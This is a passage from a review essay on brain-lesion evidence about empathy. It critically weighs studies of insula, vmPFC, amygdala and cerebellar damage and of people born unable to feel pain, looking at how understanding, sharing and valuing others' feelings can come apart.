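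The link to the insula is also uncertain. In Oishi's study, 19 of the 30 patients did poorly, and only damage to the uncinate fasciculus independently predicted errors. This bundle of nerve fibres connects the front of the temporal lobe with the underside of the frontal lobe and passes close to the insula. A stroke in the insula could therefore impair a patient's understanding of emotions by cutting connections between other regions.

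Stroke researchers still often use "empathy" to mean both understanding and sharing another person's feelings. *Loss of empathy in stroke* defines such a loss as a failure to recognise, share and infer other people's emotions. This may be partly why studies disagree. Davlasheridze's team found nine that reported impaired empathy after a stroke and five that reported no impairment.

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Poststroke Social Cognitive Function* compared 35 stroke patients with 35 healthy people and concluded that affective empathy was "selectively preserved", with a difference between the groups of only 0.02 standard deviations. The patients scored 0.42 standard deviations lower on theory of mind and 0.48 lower on recognising emotions. But the study measured affective empathy with the IRI's concern scale, on which people rate their own concern for others, not how much they share others'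 feelings. If the patients judged themselves accurately, they understood other people less well than healthy people did but were just as concerned about them, which is the reverse of the salesman's condition.

### Damage to the anterior insula

Surgeons sometimes remove tumours from the anterior insula, which can allow a more direct test. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, showed colour photographs of people in pain to patients at a Beijing hospital. Three patients had lost tissue from the anterior insula, nine had damage elsewhere and 14 had no brain damage, according to Mount Sinai's *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy*. The patients with insula damage were slower and less accurate at judging whether someone was in pain. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex did not show this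 deficit, although that region is active in the same scanning experiments. With so few patients, researchers could easily have missed a small deficit in this group.

Gu and her colleagues also gave the patients a task in which pain was irrelevant. Healthy people do worse on such a task when the photograph shows someone in pain, because the pain distracts them. The patients with insula damage did not show this effect. Few results from patients come closer to measuring shared feeling, because the task captures an involuntary reaction instead of a judgment. But these patients were also worse at noticing pain, and pain they didn't notice couldn't have distracted them. The study therefore showed that three people with insula damage responded less to others' pain, but not that they recognised the pain normally and failed to share it.

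A larger series from a neurosurgery clinic in Anhui, China, compared 17 patients with tumours in the insula with 17 patients whose tumours were further back in the brain and 30 healthy people. The insula patients did worse than both other groups at recognising emotions from faces, judging whether an injured hand or foot hurt, and working out the feelings of someone whose face was hidden. They also rated themselves lower on perspective-taking (P = 0.02) and concern (P = 0.001), but not on personal distress. They scored normally on tests of reasoning and general mental ability, so they were not doing worse at everything.

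The Anhui patients' loss of concern fits the meta-analysis of brain injuries by Clements and colleagues, in which insula damage was associated with a notably large loss of concern. But the patients had also become worse at understanding others, and those who recognised emotions best tended to report the most concern (a correlation of 0.65), so understanding and concern seem to have declined together. Some of the tumours had also spread into neighbouring tissue, so insula damage may not account for all of these changes.

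Findings from individual patients conflict. *Dynamical predictions of insular hubs for social cognition* describes patients with insula damage who could neither recognise nor feel disgust normally, and another, with a stroke in the right insula, who could do both. *Insular networks for emotional processing and social cognition* (2013) found wide-ranging problems with emotion and empathy in a patient whose damage lay beneath the cortex, and concluded that the insula's connections matter more than the insula itself. Which side of the brain matters is also in dispute. Leigh's team studied only right-sided strokes, but Corradi Dell’Acqua, in *Deficits in cognitive and affective theory of mind*, tested patients with damage on either side. Davlasheridze's review reports that this study linked trouble understanding emotions to poor functioning of the left anterior insula, and trouble understanding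 beliefs to the right prefrontal cortex.

Evidence about people's own pain raises a more basic difficulty for the shared-activation account. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a man who could still feel how unpleasant his own pain was despite severe damage to the insula on both sides, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala. Other regions may have taken over, but his case suggests that the insula and cingulate cortex are not strictly necessary for the unpleasantness of pain. If they aren't, activity there in someone watching a friend's injury is weaker evidence that the observer is reusing their own experience of pain.

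### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain because the nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals do not work. Studying them can show whether someone has to have felt pain to understand or share another person's pain, but not whether the insula is necessary, because their brains have not been injured.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested 12 such patients. To confirm the condition, the researchers applied pinpricks, hard pressure, heat and cold to the face and limbs, and no patient winced or pulled away (The Neurocritic, *Misery and Empathy*, 2006). The patients then rated how much various situations, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without anaesthetic, would hurt another person. They also judged pain from people's faces and watched film clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a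 bar or a woman falling on a treadmill. The clips showed no faces and had no cries of pain.

| What the patients did | Compared with other people |
|---|---|
| Rated the pain of situations described in words | No difference |
| Judged pain from facial expressions | Very similar |
| Rated the pain of accidents on film | Lower ratings, and more variable |
| Reported how unpleasant the clips were to watch | Weaker reactions |
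| Filled in a questionnaire on emotional empathy | No difference |

The patients knew which situations hurt, and they could recognize pain in a face. They had trouble only when they had to judge from the accident alone how much it must have hurt. People who have fallen on their backs can remember how it felt, but these patients had to rely on what others had told them.

The patients' weaker reactions to the clips are some evidence that having felt pain helps people share it. Zaki, Wager and their co-authors count blunted responses of this kind as support for an overlap between felt and observed pain. But the patients might instead have reacted less because they underestimated the pain. Someone who thinks the gymnast is barely hurt has little reason to be upset, even if he shares feelings perfectly well. The study can't separate these explanations.

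Among the patients, those with higher scores for emotional empathy gave higher ratings of other people's pain, both from faces and from accidents. There was no such link among people who could feel pain. Danziger and colleagues suggest that patients who have never felt pain need enough empathy to take other people's suffering seriously. Most people know from their own falls that a fall hurts, whether or not they care about the person who fell. The explanation is plausible, but one or two people can easily distort a correlation in a group of 12, and the correlation can't show that empathy caused the higher ratings.

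Danziger later scanned 13 patients and 13 healthy people while they watched films of injuries and faces in pain. *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (ShockMD, 2009) quotes his team's prediction that the patients' anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex would be less active, since they had no pain of their own to reuse. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that both regions became active in the patients too. The team concluded that activity in these regions does not show that people automatically engage their own pain circuits. It might reflect how upsetting the scene is, and the patients might have drawn on their experience of grief or rejection, which also activate the insula and mid-cingulate cortex.

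The two groups still seemed to respond somewhat differently. In healthy people, but not in the patients, more activity in the two regions went with more physical arousal. Jarrett takes this as a sign that healthy people simulated the pain in a more bodily way. Only the patients' empathy scores predicted activity in regions along the middle of the brain that help people take another's perspective. *Walking a fine line* (Newton, 2013) includes the vmPFC among these regions. So the patients may have reached a similar emotional response by thinking about what the other person was going through.

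The anterior insula also responds when people born without a limb see injuries to that limb, according to a review quoted in *Pain suffering and the self*. The review's explanation is again that they infer the pain instead of feeling something like it in their own body. If this is right, people can come to share a feeling by understanding it, so the two are less likely to be fully separate in an uninjured brain.

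Having felt pain doesn't guarantee a response to other people's pain either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found that people with spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on concern and perspective-taking, and linked the low scores to chronic pain. A spinal injury changes much else in a person's life, so pain may not be the only cause.

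Patients born without pain can respond to a specific kind of suffering that they have never felt. But they had presumably all been afraid, lonely or sad, and may have used those feelings to imagine what pain is like, so their cases don't show that someone with no unpleasant feelings at all could do the same.

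## Concern and the motive to help: vmPFC and amygdala damage

A person may know that someone else is suffering, and even feel it, yet do nothing to help. Suppose an old woman's heating breaks down in January. One neighbour believes her when she says she is managing. Another can see that she is miserable but crosses the road to avoid hearing about it. A third hears the whole story and is sincerely sorry, but goes home to watch football because he gives her cold house almost no weight when deciding how to spend his evening. People might say that any of these neighbours has no empathy.

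One neighbour can't read her, another doesn't want to engage with her feelings, and the third gives her welfare little weight in his decisions. Questionnaires tend not to separate these problems, and most tests with right and wrong answers measure only the ability to read others. Some researchers have instead studied the choices patients with vmPFC or amygdala damage make, such as how much money they give away. Their results suggest that vmPFC damage can make people give less weight to a stranger's welfare even when they understand her situation and are willing to think about her feelings. It is less clear whether they feel as much for her as other people do.

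### EVR and Phineas Gage

At 35, a man known as EVR had surgery to remove a large brain tumour, which left him with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. He had been a reliable worker, a husband and father, and a leader in his community. Schneider and Koenigs report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then lost his work because he had become disorganised and unreliable, went bankrupt in an unwise business venture, divorced, had a brief relationship with a disreputable partner and ended up living with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. Eslinger and Damasio, who published the case in 1985, called his condition "acquired sociopathy". Ten years earlier, Blumer and Benson had coined "pseudopsychopathy" for similar patients.

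EVR did much of the harm to himself, although both labels suggest that the injury made these people callous. Later experiments point to a wider problem with valuing things. Schneider and Koenigs describe vmPFC patients who made inconsistent choices when asked for simple preferences between foods, colours or famous people, and others who kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. EVR may therefore have given too little weight to his family in particular, or he may have weighed everything badly.

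The older and more famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. An explosion in 1848 drove an iron rod through his head. Scheffer and colleagues repeat the usual account, in which a popular and responsible man kept his speech, memory and intelligence but stopped caring about other people's feelings. The best-known description of his changed character appeared only in 1868, after his death. Nobody tested his understanding, feelings or generosity, so we can't tell from his case which of them he lost.

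### A money game with a grieving man

*Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* (Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel, 2018) used a staged encounter to test how patients behave when someone else is suffering. The researchers told eight patients with vmPFC damage, eight with damage elsewhere in the brain and eight healthy people that they would play a money game against two men in another room.

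The participant listened over an intercom as a man chatted to a research assistant about everyday matters such as playing cards. The participant then played 20 rounds of the ultimatum game with him. In each round, the participant offered him a share of $10, and if he refused it, both got nothing. Next, the participant overheard a second man talking about the anniversary of his son's death and his grief, and played the game again with him. Both voices were in fact recordings of actors.

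| | vmPFC damage | Other damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total offers for the grieving man | −$8 to +$8.67 | +$2 to +$24 | +$3 to +$16 |
| Average rise in self-rated sympathy and compassion (five-point scale) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| People who wrote of sympathy or sadness | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average score on a test of social blunders | 82% | 63% | 83% |

All 16 comparison participants offered the grieving man more than they had offered the other man. Two vmPFC patients offered him more, two hardly changed their offers, and four offered him less. The vmPFC group differed from both the patients with other damage (P = 0.006) and the healthy group (P = 0.02).

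Poor understanding does not seem to explain this. The vmPFC patients were as good as healthy people at spotting social blunders in written stories, and seven of the eight described the man's loss in words such as "sad" or "sympathy". The patients with other damage did worse on the stories but gave more. If that pattern is real, one group was better at understanding and the other was more responsive to need, which is the kind of crossover a double dissociation requires. However, the difference in story scores was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests the researchers ran.

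The evidence that the vmPFC patients also felt for the man is weaker than the count of seven out of eight makes it look. The raters counted any answer that contained one of the chosen words, even if it only described him. One patient wrote "Sad person since son's death", and another called him emotional, sad and articulate, which the telephone salesman could also have written. Only three of the eight clearly reported feeling sorry or compassionate. On the rating scale, the vmPFC patients' sympathy rose about half as much as that of the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21), but Beadle and colleagues also tested whether the groups were equivalent and could not show that they were.

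The game has weaknesses as a measure of concern. Everyone met the grieving man second, so the comparison groups might have become more generous because they had played before. However, a similar experiment with healthy people found no effect of order. Offers in the ultimatum game are also partly strategic, since the other player may refuse a low one. Finally, any money offered to the other man came out of the participant's own share, so the patients might have cared as much about him as anyone else did but cared more about money.

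### Choosing whether to empathise

Another possibility is that vmPFC patients avoid engaging with other people's feelings. They might understand the grieving man when a researcher asks about him, but otherwise prefer not to think about what he is going through. Scheffer and colleagues expected vmPFC patients to show this avoidance. They tested 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 13 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people on two card tasks, each with 40 choices.

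In the affective empathy task, participants chose between two decks before each photograph of a child refugee. They had to focus on what the child was feeling and write about it if they chose the "feel" deck, or write about the child's outward appearance if they chose the "describe" deck. In the cognitive empathy task, they looked at an emotional picture and judged either how a named stranger would feel about it or how they felt themselves. Participants had to wait at least ten seconds before submitting an answer from any deck, so they could not save time by avoiding empathy.

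| Share of choices for the empathy deck | vmPFC damage | Other damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective task | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Cognitive task | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The vmPFC patients chose the empathy decks about as often as the others did. If the injury had made them unwilling to engage with other people's feelings, they should have chosen the easy alternative more often, since there was no penalty for doing so. They also didn't seem to be forcing themselves. Healthy people rated the "feel" deck as clearly more effortful than the "describe" deck (3.44 against 2.28), whereas the vmPFC patients rated the two decks more alike (2.88 against 2.46). The patients with other damage also rated the decks almost the same, so the similar ratings may be a general effect of brain injury.

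The study had so few participants that it can rule out only a large loss of willingness. Based on the published averages and spreads, the vmPFC patients' true rate in the affective task could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points below that of healthy people to 28 points above it. In the cognitive task, it could be anywhere from about 15 points below to 19 above, and a 15-point drop would be roughly half of healthy people's rate.

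Indifference could also explain the affective result. A patient who did not care which deck he used would choose each about half the time, and the vmPFC group's 47% is close to that. This could look like normal willingness, particularly in patients whose preferences are unstable in other ways. Indifference can't explain the cognitive result, because on that task the patients avoided the empathy deck about as much as everyone else.

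Choosing a deck is also much easier than empathising in daily life. Patients were told that there were feelings to think about and had 40 chances to do so. Nobody in the photographs needed anything from them, and they never had to notice that someone was upset. Scheffer and colleagues point out that vmPFC patients are known to do well in structured tests and then behave badly outside the laboratory, much as offenders with psychopathy may show empathy when asked but not otherwise. The researchers also did not test whether these patients could read emotions accurately, so the study can't show that the same people had normal willingness and poor understanding, or the reverse.

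### Working for someone else's reward

Even if vmPFC patients are willing to consider other people's feelings, they may give those people's welfare little weight when they act. Money games are a poor test of this, because giving more to someone else means keeping less. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking people to give effort instead of money. They tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people, a large sample for this kind of research.

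Before the task, each participant met a stranger but saw only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from behind a door. On each trial, the participant could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength to earn between two and ten credits. The credits went to the participant on 75 trials and to the stranger on 75 others. The stranger would never know who had earned them. Participants believed that the credits would be converted into real money. The stranger worked with the researchers, but no participant reported doubting the story.

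The vmPFC patients earned about as many credits for themselves as the comparison groups did, but about a quarter fewer for the stranger. They accepted fewer offers to work for the stranger, and when they did accept, they squeezed hard enough on only 87% of trials, compared with 95% when working for themselves. Healthy people succeeded on about 97% of trials in both cases. The patients were therefore strong enough to do the work, but sometimes agreed to help and then didn't squeeze hard enough.

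Lockwood and colleagues also estimated how much effort reduced the value of a reward. In the model that best fitted people's choices, the value of an offer falls with the square of the effort:

value = reward − *K* × effort²

A higher *K* means that effort puts a person off more. For example, a hypothetical offer of 6 credits at effort level 4 is worth 6 − 0.2 × 16 = 2.8 to someone with a *K* of 0.2, who would choose it over the single credit for resting. To someone with a *K* of 0.44, the same offer is worth about −1, so they would rest. When the reward was for the stranger, *K* was about 2.2 times as high in vmPFC patients as in patients with damage elsewhere. When the reward was for themselves, the two groups had almost the same *K*. All three groups were more reluctant to work for the stranger than for themselves, so vmPFC damage strengthened a bias that the other groups also had.

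This is the best evidence so far that vmPFC damage can lower the weight people give to another person's welfare. Participants did not have to work out what the stranger wanted, because the screen showed how many credits she would get. She was not suffering, so there was little distress to share or avoid. A general loss of motivation would also have reduced what the patients earned for themselves. But some patients may also have had trouble understanding others or felt less for them, since the researchers did not report testing for either.

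Damage near the midline of the vmPFC was associated with less willingness to help the stranger, while damage further to the side was associated with more willingness than other vmPFC patients showed. A group average can therefore hide opposite effects, which may be one reason small studies of "vmPFC patients" disagree.

Money games give broadly similar results. In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* (Krajbich et al., 2009), six patients with vmPFC damage played several games. They gave away less than healthy people and were less trustworthy. The researchers fitted the choices with a model in which unequal payoffs reduce a player's satisfaction, with an "envy" term for getting less than the other player and a "guilt" term for getting more. Suppose a player can keep $8 out of $10, which puts him $6 ahead. If each dollar of advantage bothers him as much as losing 60 cents, that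 split is worth only $4.40 to him, and he will prefer an equal split, which gives him $5. If it bothers him as much as losing 10 cents, the unequal split is worth $7.40 and he will keep the $8. The patients behaved like players with a weak guilt term, though the term describes their choices and no one measured the feeling itself. Their expectations of what other people would do were normal, so they could predict other players and still give little weight to what those players received.

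Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino (2013), in *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, tested ten more patients. In a trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Healthy people invested less when a person would decide the return than when a computer would decide it at random. The patients invested similar amounts either way, as if the risk of betrayal made no difference to them. As trustees, they returned less than the comparison groups did, so their willingness to invest in a stranger was not necessarily kindness.

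### Generosity after amygdala damage

Researchers have also looked for the origin of callousness in the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in each temporal lobe. People with amygdala damage often have trouble recognising fear in faces, and brain scans link a smaller or less active amygdala to psychopathic traits. Yet one of the best-known patients with such damage, SM, seems to be unusually kind. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic illness, destroyed her amygdala on both sides. She once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger, although she was poor herself, and she walked several miles through a thunderstorm to comfort a friend.

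With patients like her in mind, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* that people with amygdala damage would be more willing than others to empathise. They gave the two card tasks to 21 such patients, 22 patients with other damage and 24 healthy people. The amygdala patients were about as willing as the others. They chose the empathy deck 43% of the time in the affective task, compared with 39% and 52% in the other groups, and the three groups were similarly close in the cognitive task. But the other two groups found focusing on a child's feelings more unpleasant than describing the child's appearance, and the amygdala patients did not. They may be less troubled by other people's distress, which could make it easier for them to approach someone who needs help.

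All 21 patients had damage on only one side, so the intact amygdala may have compensated, and the result is weak evidence about people like SM. It is also somewhat unclear what the card tasks measure. In this study, how often people chose empathy in one task was unrelated to how often they chose it in the other (a correlation of 0.01), although the correlation was 0.39 in the vmPFC study. If there is a general willingness to empathise, the two tasks don't measure it consistently.

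Researchers have also tested people with Urbach–Wiethe disease whose damage is confined to one part of the amygdala, the basolateral amygdala, on both sides of the brain. Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013), in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, found that people with this damage invested almost twice as much in strangers in a trust game as healthy people did, although they did not expect to get more back or consider the strangers more trustworthy. But Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, found that five women with such damage were less generous than 16 women without it. The women divided money with eight people they had named, from the person closest to them to a complete stranger. Everyone gave less to more distant people, but the amounts fell more steeply among the women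 with amygdala damage. Four of the five were still willing to help those closest to them, but one was ungenerous even to her best friend.

In *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* (Scientific American), Kalenscher tries to reconcile these findings. He suggests that people use the basolateral amygdala to adjust their behaviour to the social situation, and that without it they fall back on simple habits. These might be to trust everyone in a trust game, to keep the money in a sharing game unless the other person is very close to them, and never to harm anyone in a moral dilemma. The last habit would explain why the patients in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022) would not sacrifice one person even to save thousands.

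Almost any result would fit this explanation, since one can choose the habit after seeing what the patients did. A simpler explanation for their generosity in the trust game is that they don't learn whom to distrust, not that they care more about strangers. People with this damage send money even to partners who have failed to repay them, and *The Human Basolateral Amygdala Is Indispensable for Social Experiential Learning* concludes that people need this region to learn from such experiences. The sharing game is a better test of concern, because nobody can repay the gift within the game. Differences in empathy did not explain the women's lower generosity there, which suggests that the weight people give to others can change without a change in empathy. But with only five patients, the study could easily have missed even a strong link to empathy.

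### Can valuing fail by itself?

There is fairly good evidence that people can fail to value another person's welfare while still understanding that person. Some vmPFC patients predict other players' behavior normally, spot social blunders and know that a man has lost his son, yet give less than other people do. The vmPFC patients in the 2009 study who failed false-belief stories seem to contradict this, but Beadle and colleagues point out that many of them had closed head injuries, and so perhaps wider damage. None of the patients Beadle and colleagues studied had such an injury.

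It is harder to show that valuing can fail while feeling stays intact. The patients who overheard the grieving man may have felt less for him than other people did, but the groups were too small to tell. Other research on emotion after vmPFC damage is mixed. Schneider and Koenigs describe studies in which patients sweated less when they saw disturbing pictures or reported much weaker negative emotions, but also one in which patients responded normally when researchers tried to change their mood.

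A gambling experiment suggests why patients with vmPFC damage might feel concern for someone and still not choose to help him. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy players gradually start to sweat slightly before they draw from a losing deck, and learn to avoid it. Patients with vmPFC damage don't show this response and keep drawing from the losing decks. Bechara and Damasio proposed that the vmPFC is necessary for emotions about events that a person only anticipates, but not for emotions about events as they happen. If they are right, a patient could feel sorry for the grieving man while he is talking, but fail to value his welfare when choosing whether to give him money, because the thought of keeping it from him produces no feeling.

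Alternatively, the vmPFC might weigh costs against benefits whether or not feeling is involved. If so, valuing could fail even in someone whose feelings were normal throughout. Beadle and colleagues suggest recording patients' heart rate and skin conductance while they listen to someone who is suffering. Recording both again while the patients decide how much to give would help separate the two explanations.

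Whichever is right, these patients only partly resemble the telephone salesman. When the rewards are on the screen in front of them, they look after their own interests about as well as other people do and neglect a stranger's. But the salesman runs a profitable fraud, which takes planning and self-control, and EVR could not keep a job.

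## Cerebellar damage: thinking and emotion altered together

The cerebellum, a structure under the back of the brain, is best known for coordinating movement. Damage to it can also change how people think, how well they understand others and how well they control their own emotions. These changes usually occur together, so they are weak evidence that an injury can remove concern for others while sparing understanding of them. Some evidence suggests that people use different parts of the cerebellum to predict others and to regulate their own emotions. But nobody seems to have tested whether patients with cerebellar damage still help people in need.

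### From movement to social prediction

If a man lifts an empty milk carton that he believes is full, he braces for the weight and his hand flies upwards. *The Cerebellar Predictions for Social Interactions* (Clausi, Olivito and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard account of such cases, in which the cerebellum combines the brain's command to the muscles with information from the senses to predict how the movement will feel. If the actual sensation differs, the cerebellum sends an error signal that corrects the movement and improves the next prediction. People with cerebellar damage often reach past a cup or stop short of it, which is called dysmetria.

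Researchers had an anatomical reason to extend this account to thought. In monkeys, brain areas involved in planning, spatial reasoning and emotion connect to the cerebellum through the brainstem, as do the areas that control movement. The cerebellum connects back to many of these areas. One theory proposes that the cerebellum performs the same operation on all the input it receives. If so, it should help to predict more than movements.

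The cerebellum may also help people predict how others will react. A woman who teases a colleague expects him to laugh. When he goes quiet instead, she notices the mismatch, apologises and is more careful the next time. Clausi and her colleagues suggest that the cerebellum supports this kind of learning by storing familiar sequences of social events and detecting departures from them. The neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann has proposed a broader idea, "dysmetria of thought". On this view, as Ciricugno, Oldrati and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cerebellar Neurostimulation for Boosting Social and Affective Functions*, a patient's thoughts and emotions can overshoot or undershoot what a situation calls for, much as his hand can miss a cup he reaches for.

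### Schmahmann and Sherman's 20 patients

In *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome*, Schmahmann and Sherman (1998) examined 20 patients whose disease seemed confined to the cerebellum. Thirteen had had a stroke, three had an inflamed cerebellum after an infection, three had a cerebellum that was wasting away, and one had had a tumour removed. They did not choose patients for their mental symptoms, and they excluded anyone with a previous psychiatric diagnosis or visible damage elsewhere in the brain.

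Eighteen patients had trouble with executive functions, such as planning, switching between tasks or holding information in mind. Nineteen had trouble drawing or copying diagrams, and 13 had difficulty naming things. Patients could draw the individual lines but lost track of how the figure fitted together, so clumsy hands did not explain the poor drawings. The 13 patients who took a full intelligence test scored, on average, one standard deviation below the norm.

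Fifteen patients had trouble regulating their behaviour and emotions. Some showed little emotion, while others were impulsive, flippant or too familiar with strangers. A lawyer whose stroke had damaged both sides of the cerebellum alternated between apathy and overfamiliarity, swore often and tried to kiss the examiner. Schmahmann and Sherman called the combination of executive, spatial, language and emotional problems "cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome".

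Emotion was rarely affected without thinking. The counts imply that at least 13 of the 20 patients had both executive problems and changed behaviour, and that at most two had changed behaviour without executive problems. At least three had executive problems without a marked change in behaviour.

However, all the patients with pronounced emotional symptoms had damage involving the vermis, a strip along the cerebellum's midline. Schmahmann and Sherman also cite a study of children who had had cerebellar tumours removed. Eight of 14 children with damage to the vermis had dramatic mood swings and unusual giddiness, and none with an intact vermis did. Later researchers therefore often divide the cerebellum into a "limbic" part, which includes the vermis, and a "cognitive" part further to the sides, as Argyropoulos, Lupo and Olivito (2022) do in *The cerebellar role in psychiatric disorders*.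 Scans of people at rest fit this division. Activity in the vermis rises and falls with activity in the amygdala and hippocampus, while activity in Crus II, an area at the back of the cerebellum, rises and falls with activity in the cerebral regions people use to infer mental states.

Individual patients don't fit this division so neatly. The patient who had a tumour removed, a college student, had lost tissue from the vermis and the area beside it. She undressed in the corridors, spoke in baby talk and curled up under the bedclothes, but she also had problems in almost every area of thinking. When asked how a dog and a cat are alike, she answered that a dog is brown, and her planning in a maze test was at the level of an eight-year-old. She recovered slowly and returned to college two years after the operation, on a remedial course.

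Scans of three patients showed reduced blood flow or activity in parts of the cerebral hemispheres that had lost some of their input from the cerebellum. Schmahmann and Sherman acknowledge that they could not tell how much of the abnormal behaviour came from these regions. They also warn against detailed conclusions about which part of the cerebellum does what, because their patients were few and had different kinds of damage.

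Recent work on the emotional side of the syndrome has not separated its parts much further. Burt and Schmahmann (2026), in *Factor analysis validates the internal structure of the Cerebellar Neuropsychiatric Rating Scale*, asked 279 patients how often they experienced 50 symptoms. The answers were consistent with five groups of symptoms: attention, emotional control, social skills, autism-like traits, and psychosis-like traits. Six groups also fitted acceptably, and the researchers preferred five partly because they made more clinical sense. In an earlier study, scores for each group correlated with outside measures of every kind, including measures of unrelated problems, so a patient who reports poor social skills is likely to report many other problems too.

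### Inferring beliefs after a penetrating injury

Schmahmann and Sherman did not test theory of mind, but Beuriat, Cohen-Zimerman and colleagues did in *Evidence of the role of the cerebellum in cognitive theory of mind* (2022). They tested 193 American veterans with penetrating head injuries from the Vietnam War and 52 veterans without brain injuries. The veterans were in their late fifties, so any deficits had lasted for decades.

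One test used stories about beliefs and intentions. In one, a boy knows his brother always lies, so when the brother says a stolen bat is under the bed, the boy looks in the cupboard. To account for trouble understanding stories in general, the researchers subtracted each veteran's score on stories about physical events from his score on these stories. The other test used stories about social blunders, which involve both beliefs and feelings.

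The researchers then divided images of the brain into small cubes and tested whether veterans with damage in each cube did worse than veterans without it. In the cerebellum, low scores on the belief stories were associated with damage to 34 cubes in an area called left lobule VI and four in the neighbouring left Crus I. Failure to recognise blunders was not associated with damage to any part of the cerebellum. Beuriat and colleagues concluded that the left cerebellum is necessary for some kinds of theory of mind but not others.

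This conclusion rests on very few people. Only 24 of the veterans had any cerebellar damage, and many of them had damage elsewhere too. The comparison between the two sides of the cerebellum involved six men with damage on the left and eight with damage on the right.

| Average score | Belief stories (out of 16) | Physical stories (out of 16) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cerebellar damage | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
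| Right cerebellar damage | 11 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| No brain injury | not given | not given | −0.1 |

The men with left-sided damage did about equally badly on both kinds of story, so they may have had trouble with stories in general. Their difference score was also close to that of the uninjured veterans. The two cerebellar groups differed mainly because the men with right-sided damage did unusually well on belief stories compared with physical ones, and this difference only just reached significance in a one-tailed test (P = 0.05). The paper also reports that greater damage in left Crus I was linked to lower scores, but the published coefficient is positive, which would mean the opposite unless it is a misprint.

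### Patients with cerebellar degeneration

Researchers have studied larger groups of patients with diseases that slowly destroy the cerebellum. Clausi and colleagues tested 27 patients with cerebellar atrophy and 27 healthy people. *Social Cognition in Patients With Cerebellar Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Tamaš, Kostić and colleagues, 2021) compared 34 patients with 34 healthy people. The table compares both studies' results with those of the injured veterans.

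| Task | Clausi and colleagues | Tamaš and colleagues | Beuriat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a mental state from a photograph of someone's eyes | Impaired (P = 0.004) | Impaired | Not tested |
| Recognise and explain social blunders | Impaired (P = 0.018) | Impaired | No link to cerebellar damage |
| Explain lies, bluffs or false beliefs in stories | Impaired (P = 0.041) | Not tested | Linked to left cerebellar damage |
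| Name a character's emotion in a simple story | Normal (P = 0.34) | Not tested | Not tested |

Clausi and colleagues see these results as support for the prediction account. In their view, a blunder or a bluff is hard to follow because events depart from what one expects, whereas the emotion stories lead to an obvious feeling. Their patients also performed normally on control stories that contained no blunder. But the emotion and control stories may have been easier. The eyes test fits the account less well, because it produced the clearest deficit although a photograph contains no sequence of events to predict. The researchers had to propose a different process for this test, in which people match an expression to ones they remember.

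The account is also flexible enough to fit conflicting results. Clausi and colleagues hold that recognising a blunder takes a lot of prediction, and that this explains why their patients found it hard. Beuriat and colleagues treat the same kind of test as mainly emotional and suggest that emotional tasks need less prediction, which would explain why cerebellar damage made no difference to their veterans' scores. Almost any pattern of scores can count as support unless researchers decide in advance how much prediction a task requires.

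A small pilot study, *The role of the cerebellum in reconstructing social action sequences* (2019), tested the idea more directly by asking patients with cerebellar damage and healthy people to put cartoon pictures in order. The patients did clearly worse than the healthy people when a story depended on someone's false belief, but performed nearly normally when it showed a mechanical event or a familiar social routine. All the stories required putting events in order, so a general problem with sequences can't easily explain the result, although the false-belief stories may have been the hardest.

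Weaknesses in other mental abilities could also explain some of the failures. Tamaš and colleagues found that patients' scores on an object-naming test best predicted their scores on both social tests. This makes sense for the eyes test, in which people choose one of four words for a mental state. Attention and memory scores also helped to predict how well patients recognised blunders. Clausi and colleagues, by contrast, found little general mental decline in their patients, and social scores were unrelated to executive scores. But they judged general ability against published norms, and they point out that such norms often miss mild deficits that a comparison with healthy volunteers would reveal.

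Understanding also seems to be worse when the damage extends beyond the cerebellum. Tamaš and colleagues tested 18 patients with spinocerebellar ataxia type 1 or 2, both inherited diseases, who had also lost tissue in the brainstem and cerebral cortex. They averaged 64% on the blunder stories, compared with 79% for 16 patients with a disease of unknown cause whose damage was mainly in the cerebellum, and 92% for healthy people. Damage largely confined to the cerebellum may therefore be enough to impair understanding.

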